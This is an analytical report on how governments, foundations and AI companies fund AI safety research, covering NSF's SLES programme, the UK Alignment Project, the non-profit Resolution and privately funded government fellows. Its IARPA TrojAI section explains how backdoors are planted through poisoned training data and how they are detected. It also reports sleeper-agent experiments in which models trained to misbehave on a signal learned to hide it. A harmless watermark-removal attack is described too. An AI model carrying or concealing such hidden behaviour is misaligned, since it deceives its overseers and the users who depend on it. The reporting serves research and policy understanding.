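Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and must brake. Its sensor has a typical error of 2 metres, and the network brakes unless the reading is above 24 metres. The car fails to brake only if the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 4 metres, which has a probability of about 2.3 per cent. Ordinary verification would show only that a failure is possible. Tran's group is extending the method to statements about time, such as that the car keeps its distance until it has stopped, and plans to test it on small self-driving cars. The group published the basic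 method in 2023, before the SLES award began, so the grant supported research already under way.

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania want robots to learn from the surprises they meet after deployment. Matni told Mallon that some data are much more useful for safety than others. A four-legged robot learns little from walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping on oil, and there is not yet a theory for measuring that difference precisely. His talk in Philadelphia was about domain randomisation, in which engineers train a controller on many simulated versions of a machine, each with slightly different properties. He reported that the method needs relatively little data from the real machine.

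Some companies want to put an invisible statistical pattern, called a watermark, into AI-generated text and images so that others can recognise them. The Harvard group's best-known result, the subject of a talk by Hanlin Zhang, is that strong watermarking is impossible if an attacker can tell whether a text or image is still good and can make small changes that usually keep it good. Enough of these changes remove the watermark while keeping the output good, and the attacker does not need to know how the watermark works. The result is useful to governments considering whether to require watermarks. Because it concerns a deliberate attacker, it also shows how hard it was to keep adversaries out of the programme's research.

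These are respectable results for projects about a year old. Only the Harvard one concerns generative AI, and none addresses how people could keep control of an AI system more capable than themselves.

### IARPA's search for hidden backdoors

The government was already paying for a different kind of AI safety research. IARPA announced its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme, TrojAI, in February 2019, four years before NSF's call, and started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), does not mention support from any foundation.

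A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In an early example, an image classifier recognised road signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a small visual mark on it. An attacker can create a backdoor by altering a tiny part of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.1 per cent of a language model's early training data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later safety training.

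Organisations often use AI models that others have trained, and cannot examine the training data. IARPA therefore gave its research teams finished models and asked them to identify which ones contained a backdoor. For each round, NIST and other testers prepared models with and without backdoors, kept the test models secret, and published the scores. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter. The programme followed the ARPA model fairly closely, and its rounds became harder as AI advanced.

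| Date | What the models did |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images |
| March to September 2021 | Judged the tone of texts, picked out names, answered questions |
| July 2022 | Located objects in images |
| December 2022 | Detected malicious PDF files |
| July 2023 | Learned by trial and error in a simple game-like world |
| February 2024 | Spotted hackers' commands in network traffic |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) |
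| June and October 2024 | Classified images and followed instructions; teams had to remove the backdoors |

Two methods of detecting backdoors emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast and works best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor in large ones are too faint to detect this way. The other works backwards to find an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on language, so teams had to redo much of their work in each new field.

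Reese and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still cannot remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Searching for triggers the old way is no longer feasible in large language models, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. The researchers also found "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its data, such as that cows always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit natural trojans much like planted ones, but some methods for finding backdoors can also help to find and repair the natural ones.

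This last finding matters for AI alignment as well as security. A model might behave well in every test and badly in a situation its developers did not foresee, whether or not anyone intended it. Reese and colleagues discuss experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave when given a signal. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Intelligence agencies' worries about sabotage had thus led IARPA to fund research close to Open Philanthropy's concerns.

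### Whether the gift increased public spending

TrojAI shows that the government would pay for some AI safety research without a donor, but it does not show that NSF would have started SLES, because the two programmes hardly overlap. IARPA's programme dealt with deliberate attacks, which NSF excluded. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, is a closer comparison because it funded ways to verify learning-enabled vehicles and other machines. TrojAI and Assured Autonomy both came from security agencies and, unlike SLES, followed the ARPA model.

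The result for SLES depends on what NSF would have spent without the gift. The planned $20 million probably included the gift, which would make NSF's own share $15 million.

| NSF's spending on the same research without the gift | Extra public money per private dollar |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +3 |
| $10 million | +1 |
| $15 million | 0 |
| $20 million | −1 |

The first row is too generous because NSF has long funded research on control, cyber-physical systems and formal methods, and many SLES investigators could have applied to those programmes instead. Hoang-Dung Tran, who leads the Nebraska project, is an example. His University of Florida staff page, *Dung Tran*, lists several other NSF grants, including one for a tool that calculates the safety of machines with learned components and one on trustworthy autonomy. NSF therefore probably spent some of its $15 million on research that it would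 have supported through another programme.

The $15 million was also a small sum for NSF. The agency invests more than $700 million a year in AI, according to *Super Intelligence*, its page on the field, which it renamed after an executive order in September 2026. Its share of SLES was about 1 per cent of that amount. The gift probably made no difference to the total for AI research in general. For research with safety as its stated aim, some increase is plausible, and a ratio between 0 and 1 seems a reasonable guess.

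A donor interested mainly in language models might do a less flattering calculation. They were the main subject of two of the 11 projects in the first round. If the same share applied to the whole $20 million, and projects were of similar size, the programme spent about $3.6 million on them:

2/11 × $20 million ≈ $3.6 million

Open Philanthropy could have spent more than that on language model research by giving its $5 million directly to researchers in the field. The estimate is crude, and the second round may have included more language model projects. It also assigns no value to the other research, some of which might eventually apply to language models. But it shows that a gift can attract three public dollars for each private one and still fund less of the research the donor most wanted.

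### NSF after the gift

NSF's programme page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is now marked "archived". The call covered only two rounds, and there is no sign of a third, with or without a partner. The existing awards continue. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists the university's part of Tran's project as $270,913, from December 2023 to November 2026. The University of Florida lists the main part from January 2026 to July 2027, and a copy of the abstract on FindGrants, a grant-search site, still credits Open Philanthropy. The Florida award is almost certainly the 2023 one, which moved there with Tran, although it looks new.

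In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, especially those concerned with diversity or misinformation. The White House then proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. According to its abstract, Tran's project will give priority to students from under-represented minorities, which could have made it a target, but NSF let it continue. Private money may have offered a little protection, since cancelling a joint project would have annoyed a partner, though there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

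NSF has taken up AI safety again for a different reason. In 2026 NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a research programme for national security that they run with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University teams will work on 15 problems in three areas:

- interpretability, or making a model's behaviour understandable to people
- control, which includes preparing to keep "meaningful human control" over more capable future systems
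- robustness against deliberate attack

AI companies and more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems, and officials will revise the list every six months. The announcement lists no foundation as a partner.

Interpretability and control are closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than most of what SLES funded. NSF officials who had run SLES may have found AI Forge easier to support, but the announcement of AI Forge does not mention SLES. It presents the programme as a response to military and intelligence needs that companies have little commercial reason to meet. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023, and the government would probably have taken up interpretability and control without Open Philanthropy's $5 million gift.

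### Independence and control

Open Philanthropy's clearest gain from working with NSF was academic standing for AI safety. American universities value NSF grants highly, partly because other scientists have judged the proposals. Naira Hovakimyan, an aerospace engineer who leads one of the projects, called the award "very prestigious" in a University of Illinois article. Her team is designing a system that switches a car or aircraft from a learned controller to a safer one when necessary. An engineer like her might never have applied to a foundation known for its interest in AI catastrophe. NSF also spread the money by limiting each researcher to two awards over the life of the programme, and introduced people from different fields to each other by requiring yearly meetings.

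Independence also makes the results more credible. The donors did not vote on any SLES proposals, so critics could hardly complain that a few wealthy donors decided what it studied, as they sometimes do about other AI safety research.

The drawback was that reviewers and applicants interpreted "safety" as their own fields already did. It is unclear how much the money changed what researchers studied. Tran had his method before the award, and peer reviewers generally favour applicants with a record in what they propose. Some researchers probably turned to new problems, and others described existing work in the programme's terms.

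NSF can offer partners a larger role than Open Philanthropy had. The Federation of American Scientists describes a wildfire research programme in which NSF and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation shared the review of proposals. In 2024 NSF set up a Strategic Partnerships Hub to help outside funders find a suitable arrangement. A foundation whose rules do not fit NSF's can also pay through an intermediary, which lets it keep its reporting requirements but adds another organisation to manage. Sharing the review would have given Open Philanthropy more control but reduced the independence that made NSF's name valuable.

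A simpler remedy would have been a narrower call for proposals. NSF could have reserved one of the two rounds for large models, or for methods of inspecting them, and its reviewers would still have chosen the winners. But good proposals might have been scarce, because in early 2023 few university researchers had worked on the safety of large language models, and fewer still had the computing power to train one.

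## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

NSF's programme mostly funded people who study robots and control systems. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called more directly for research on AI alignment, and it invited economists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians to apply as well as computer scientists. Its Alignment Project, a pooled fund open to researchers anywhere in the world, began with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants. Several contributors build or sell advanced AI, so they are helping to pay for research that might show their own products are unsafe.

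### Who pays

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, leads the fund. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first partners, who came from government, philanthropy and industry. Six more joined in February 2026, and total funding rose by £12 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

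Only a few contributors have put a figure on their support. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is passing on up to $1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, for Canadian research only. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic would also provide computing. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million.

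| Contributor | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | July 2025 | Separate shares not stated |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to $1 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Not stated |
| AWS | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Amount not stated; includes computing |
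| OpenAI | February 2026 | Grant of £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Not stated |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Not stated |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Not stated; Renaissance helps administer OpenAI's grant |

OpenAI's grant makes up about a fifth of the £27 million. The other newcomers apparently added about £6.4 million together. It is unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits, which are less flexible than cash because researchers can use them to train and test models but not to pay a postdoctoral salary.

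Nobody outside the partnership can work out how much public money the private contributions attracted without knowing the British government's share. AISI had already launched the fund, run the competition and drawn up a shortlist when OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so their money did not prompt the original public commitment. The founding partners may have made it easier for AISI to get its own share approved, but there is no record of that. The available evidence suggests that a public body brought in private donors here, whereas Soros and Open Philanthropy had tried to bring in public money.

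### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, another 500 for the timetable and 200 for the budget. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

AISI judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, the team's ability to deliver, and "actionability", meaning whether anyone could use the results. It shortlisted 101, and each team then spent a few weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. After a second review, 60 projects in eight countries received grants.

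About 7 per cent of applicants won grants, compared with more than a quarter at NSF. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was around £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, so the money added in February nearly doubled the size of the round.

AISI wrote the research agenda itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers 11 areas, from cryptography and computational complexity to cognitive science and AI control, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. The Alignment Project told applicants that it had deliberately picked areas it thought the field underrated. It also acknowledged that it had described some areas in more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, were about "debate", in which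 two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a less capable judge can find the right answer. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, had helped develop the theory of debate.

UK AISI said a group of outside advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Two of them, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund's interest in provable guarantees. Applicants could propose other subjects, but AISI's staff and advisers had much more influence over the agenda than any donor is known to have had. Irving's team resembled an ARPA programme manager in its influence over the agenda, although a separate board made the awards.

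### What the grants are for

Many of the projects apply an established theory from another field to AI. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, are asking what an AI system should remember. An employer cannot make an employee forget a conversation, but a developer can decide what a system retains from one task to the next, and might use this to discourage bad behaviour.

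Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on training methods. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it makes few errors, but many settings would do about equally well, and engineers cannot easily predict which one training will produce. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method, based on the physics of systems that conserve energy, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will test it on larger models and see whether it can steer training towards safer outcomes.

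LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

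Canada's money went to four projects, each with $165,000 for a year and a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million replies. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 tests is only about 1 per cent:

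1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

Yet if the chatbot gives 100 million replies a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous. Jiang plans to estimate such small probabilities with statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. The problem resembles a weakness that NSF's researchers had admitted in their own methods.

The grants are recent, but results have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examines a technique in which developers give a model extra material about good behaviour between its general training and its final tuning. OpenAI has published research on the same technique, so the fund is already paying outsiders to test methods that interest one of its contributors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also supported the work with a grant. AISI allows this if applicants declare it, but it makes the fund's effect harder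 to judge, since Coefficient Giving might otherwise have paid for all of the work.

### Who chooses the projects

Under the planned process, research sponsors would review the expressions of interest, a separate panel would assess the full proposals and make recommendations, and a selection board would then decide. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might favour the teams they had helped.

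OpenAI states that its grant has no influence on this process and only pays for more projects that had already passed review. The timetable makes that believable. AISI had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's grant. That schedule would have left OpenAI few chances to influence the reviewers.

Under UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant. AISI also recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The Alignment Project therefore seems to work more like a shared competition from which contributors can pick projects to fund than a single pot of money. Canada's contribution worked that way, and CIFAR counts its four projects as part of its own research programme.

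A contributor can thus choose what its own money supports, but no rule lets it veto a project that another contributor is willing to fund. As long as the government has enough unrestricted money, a company's preferences may not matter much. If the board approves 60 projects and a company dislikes ten, the company can pay for some of the other 50 while AISI pays for the ten, and all 60 go ahead. Fungibility usually makes it hard for donors to steer an agency, and here that protects AISI from company influence. The protection would fail if companies supplied so much of the money that AISI could no longer afford the projects they avoided.

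Start-ups are funded differently. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* tells commercial applicants to expect additional terms from the funding partners. They may receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* advertised investments of between $100,000 and $2 million. Private investors presumably make the investment decisions, since their money is at risk.

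### Conflicts of interest

AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but its guidance does not define a conflict or explain what happens if AISI finds one. The rule about research sponsors covers officials who become attached to an applicant, but not companies that fund research on their own models.

Several of the fund's advisers have ties to AI companies or grantees. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant from the fund. Experts in a small field often have such ties, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in the decision about LawZero. But AISI's announcement did not say whether he had stood aside, though this would have been easy to include.

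Companies might also influence publication after an award. When one applicant asked about restrictions, and mentioned the number of funders "in the background", AISI replied that it would decide case by case, depending on the funder. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. This is a poor arrangement for research on a funder's own products, because a company about to launch a model could benefit from delaying a paper by a few months. The fund would lose little by adopting a rule that no company may delay or review a paper.

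Grantees own any intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and to pass that right on to others. AISI could use the licence to spread safety methods widely, and conceivably to share them with the companies in the coalition.

The winners' names are public. AISI's guidance and announcements leave out most of the other information an outsider would need to check for undue influence:

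- how much most contributors gave, and which projects each one paid for
- who sat on the review panel and the selection board
- whether any company scored the applications, and how
- which conflicts people declared and who withdrew from which decisions

AISI has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it tests their most advanced models. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists "priority access to top models" among the attractions of working at AISI. The risk of losing that access probably puts more pressure on AISI than the £5.6 million from OpenAI does.

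### Complaints and replies

The fund has drawn little public criticism. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the research but warned against depending on foreign technology companies that exert "undue influence" over how the country governs its data, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in the argument. His warning also has little to do with who selects alignment research. But cloud credits do encourage researchers to build their experiments on one company's machines, and moving them later can be expensive. Ministers praised the partnership without addressing this, and AISI does not seem to have replied to Boost.

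AISI did answer applicants' complaints. One applicant pointed out that a project due to start two weeks after the decision would have no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetables and that it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. It was less flexible about payment, which normally comes monthly in arrears. A new non-profit, unlike a university, may struggle to cover a researcher's salary for a month while it waits to be paid.

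### The second round

In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer. In March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said researchers could expect one. By August AISI had changed its website to say it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

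AISI gave no reason. It now describes the whole £27 million as awarded, so it would have needed new contributions. Several people who had run the first round had also left by then. In October the government announced £120 million for AISI as part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in future.

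### Other British arrangements

ARIA contributes to the Alignment Project but also runs its own AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million of public money, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme aims to show that groups of AI agents can build mathematical models of critical computer systems and machinery and then verify that they are safe. Some teams are designing languages for describing the world, stating what "safe" means, and writing proofs that a computer can check. Others are building software tools or looking for applications. When *Funded projects* was written, ARIA listed several of the theoretical projects as closed and was taking proposals on cybersecurity.

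ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, so no company has a say in what the programme studies, but its research may be further from the models that companies sell. When the Alignment Project began, Nora Ammann of ARIA called it and Safeguarded AI complementary.

In June 2026 ARIA joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a smaller call, worth $10 million (about £7.5 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant), for research on multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The subject overlaps with one of the Canadian projects, in which Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Google DeepMind helped organise this call, whereas OpenAI joined the Alignment Project after AISI had written the agenda and reviewed the proposals. A company has more influence over a programme if it joins while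 the partners are still deciding what research to ask for.

Company support is largest in the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation that uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the funding as follows:

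| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models, technical support |

The government adds these figures together as "up to £300mn", but they are not comparable. If, for example, the lab uses £60 million of one company's credits, and the company spends 40p to provide each pound's worth of service, the lab receives services with a list price of £60 million while the company spends £24 million. Any unused credits cost the company nothing. The lab also can't use its credits with a competitor that has a better model. As Stan noted, the announcement did not say over what period the government would spend its £100 million.

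Such credits may still help the lab a great deal. It will need the best models, and trusted access to models that companies restrict for safety reasons may be more useful to it than the computing. The conflict of interest is also smaller than in alignment research, because the lab's first task is to protect people from disease. The conflict would grow if the lab later investigated whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models help people to make biological weapons.

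The government also wants philanthropists to support the lab, whose non-profit status should make that easier. Earlier in October, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had promised British universities $250 million worth of computing over five years for research on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). At $50 million a year, the pledge is nominally worth more than the entire Alignment Project.

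### Resolution

While companies were offering computing to British public programmes, a philanthropic funder gave money to people who had just left one. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small research group that studies how neural networks learn, launched a non-profit called Sequent in June 2026. It soon changed its name to Resolution. In July Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million, which the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

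The $160 million grant is worth about £119 million at OpenAI's exchange rate, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's total and enough for about 265 grants of the project's average size. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Transformer, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in 2024.

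Resolution names three founders from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Other members of the alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, joined them. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley, California, and some people working from London and elsewhere. They plan to have AI systems do much of the research, directed by experienced scientists, and to use mathematical theory to guard against false progress.

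In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls AISI his favourite job to date and gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco area. His account does not suggest that a donor lured him away. He has continued to advise AISI and urged other senior researchers to apply for his old post. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought that most safety research belonged inside the AI companies, but by the time he left AISI he had come to believe that their safety teams work on too narrow a range of ideas.

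Resolution gives two reasons for staying outside the companies. It wants to avoid being drawn into the same research as everyone else, and it wants its researchers to be free to speak out loudly ("We might need to yell") if they find only obstacles to making advanced AI safe. The second reason could also apply to staying outside government, because officials who can warn ministers privately are not always free to campaign in public.

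The grant probably did not cause Irving's departure, since he was moving anyway, but it may well have affected how many colleagues followed him. A small non-profit with uncertain funding would have been a riskier choice for them, and Resolution says its pay is well above what non-profits and universities normally offer. The founders had also aimed from the start to raise $100–150 million, so they were planning for large donations before this one was public.

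AISI has since strengthened its management, though the new executives do not replace a team of alignment researchers. In August it appointed Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, as director, along with a new chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

### Where the new money will go

Private funding for AI safety was already growing. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit research group, raised the money in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. When it announced its grant, Resolution said that a huge amount of philanthropic money might soon come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock-market listing. A listing would make it easier for Anthropic's employees and early investors to sell their shares,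 and some of them may donate part of the proceeds.

These donors have good reasons to work with public programmes. Many of them will not have the staff to compare 800 proposals, and AISI has already done it. It turned down 41 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. At the average grant size, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million, less than a sixth of what Resolution received. Some presumably failed on quality, but a donor could ask AISI which of them it would have funded with more money, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

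A public fund can also give donor-funded research some independence from its donors. If someone who became rich from Anthropic shares pays directly for a study of Anthropic's models, readers may doubt the findings, whatever they are. They will doubt them less if a public board chose the researchers and the donor had no say, provided the board publishes enough for others to confirm this.

Public programmes have the disadvantage of being slower. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. AISI took nearly seven months from opening its fund to announcing the winners, although it had to compare hundreds of teams while Coefficient Giving was assessing only one. The extra months will matter a lot to people who expect highly capable AI within a few years.

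Staffing is a more serious problem, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce. When nearly all the qualified people in a field already have jobs, much of a donor's money goes on higher salaries and on moving people between employers rather than on more research. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as other groups, and that it has no plans to train researchers who still need close supervision.

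Nothing so far suggests that private money has crowded out public spending, as measured by the additionality formula. The British government promised AISI £120 million three months after Coefficient Giving's grant. But the formula measures only money, and a public programme can weaken while its budget rises if the people who know how to run it leave. The second round of the Alignment Project may be an example, though AISI has not said so.

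The effect on research as a whole could still be positive. Irving's group may achieve more at Resolution than it would have at AISI, and it intends to publish openly and pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers. The Alignment Project brought economists, physicists and statisticians into the field, which Resolution does not plan to do. If those newcomers stay, they will ease the shortage that Resolution's hiring makes worse, which is a strong argument for a second round.

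So far, companies have mostly given the British state computing and access to models, and the largest private cash grant has gone to an organisation outside the state. Computing credits are cheap for companies to give and may help sell their products, while cash lets a non-profit hire whom it likes. If this pattern continues, AISI and the universities will have plenty of computing but will find it harder to keep the people who know how to use it.

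## Privately paid staff inside government science and technology offices

Several people who ran the Alignment Project left government for a non-profit that a private donor supports. Donors have also paid for specialists to work inside government offices for a year or two. Two American examples became public controversies. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped pay for staff in the White House science office, and Open Philanthropy backed the Horizon fellowships, which place specialists in AI and biosecurity in federal agencies and Congress.

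### How an outside body can pay

Federal employees normally may not take a salary from anyone else for their official work. The main exception is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, agencies may temporarily bring in people from state and local governments, universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and other eligible organisations. Some non-profits qualify, but companies do not. The home employer usually keeps paying the person, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost.

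Donors usually pay for staff through a non-profit, which employs them as fellows and lends them to an agency. Congressional offices also accept fellows, under their own rules. Agencies can also use unpaid consultants, who may keep an outside job.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | The home employer, sometimes with a refund from the agency | Federal conflict-of-interest law, which covers the home employer's finances as well as the person's own |
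| Non-profit fellowship in an agency | The non-profit, with donors' money | Usually the same, since most of these fellows come in under the IPA |
| Non-profit fellowship in Congress | The non-profit, with donors' money | House or Senate ethics rules |
| Unpaid consultant | Nobody, or an outside employer | Conflict-of-interest law applies, but the ban on outside pay does not |

The conflict-of-interest law has a gap that matters in both controversies. A fellow whose salary comes from a non-profit may not work on a matter that would affect the non-profit's finances, but the law does not automatically bar work that would affect its donors' finances. Under a broader rule, officials should consult an ethics adviser when a reasonable person might doubt their impartiality, but the rule leaves much to the adviser's judgement.

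Privately paid staff may also have less authority than their colleagues. The personnel office told auditors that people on IPA assignments can lead projects and assign work but cannot review or reward federal employees, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program?* (2022). The office's written guidance had said only that they could supervise.

People on these assignments made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce in the agencies GAO examined for its 2022 audit. No reliable figure exists for the whole government because the personnel office lacks the data, MeriTalk reported.

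### Schmidt and the White House science office

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and helps coordinate research across agencies. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of two OSTP employees. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*, more than a dozen others had been "associates" of Schmidt, which is a loose term.

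Schmidt Futures is a limited liability company, so it could not lend staff directly under the IPA. Instead, it funded the Day One Project at the Federation of American Scientists, and the Federation paid the fellows. The Federation, a policy organisation, later hosted the meeting between foundations and NSF. Republican senator Chuck Grassley described one case in a letter to OSTP that drew on Politico's reporting (Grassley 2023). In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote in an email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Aidinoff held a Federation fellowship for six weeks, which ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff.

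OSTP's lawyers had objected to such arrangements. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, reports that the lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Two more officials were still working part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Eric Lander, OSTP's director, used to run the institute, and Schmidt chaired its board.

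Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, warned Lander that letting staff take outside funding broke ethics rules, according to a complaint described in The Independent's *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*. Lander later demoted Wallace. Most of the complaint concerned bullying. A White House investigation found credible evidence of bullying but nothing wrong with the demotion, and Lander resigned in February 2022. A White House official denied that Lander had broken ethics rules, saying that ethics counsel had approved the funding arrangements and that Congress had given agencies several ways to use externally paid staff. Government lawyers therefore disagreed, and no court or inspector is known to have settled the question.

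Schmidt Futures replied on the day the story appeared. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and said that the government had used pooled philanthropic money for staff for more than 25 years. According to the statement, Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the Federation's fund, and a neutral party administered the money. The statement also said that OSTP made all its own appointments and that Schmidt Futures had no control over who got a post or what policies they worked on.

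The email about Aidinoff fits only part of this reply. It suggests that officials had already picked their candidate before they looked for money to pay the salary, so Schmidt Futures may well have had no say in the choice. But it also names one donor as the source of one person's pay, which a pooled fund is supposed to prevent. According to Grassley, Politico found that White House officials sometimes treated the Federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

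The placements went well beyond OSTP. In December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 24 Federation fellows in offices including the Energy, Education and Transportation departments and the Office of Management and Budget (*Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*). The group argues that many of the posts matched Schmidt's financial interests. For example, the Energy Department had at least six fellows working on clean energy, and Schmidt had invested in clean energy start-ups. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schmidt's investments were so varied that almost any technology post in government would have matched one of them.

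### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon fellowships began within a programme of their donor, Open Philanthropy. In January 2022 the foundation recommended $2,869,940 for that year's "Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship", which it listed under both biosecurity and AI risk (Open Philanthropy, 2022). According to Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, the people running the fellowship worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate non-profit and pay the fellows themselves (quoted in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the right-wing magazine *The New American*).

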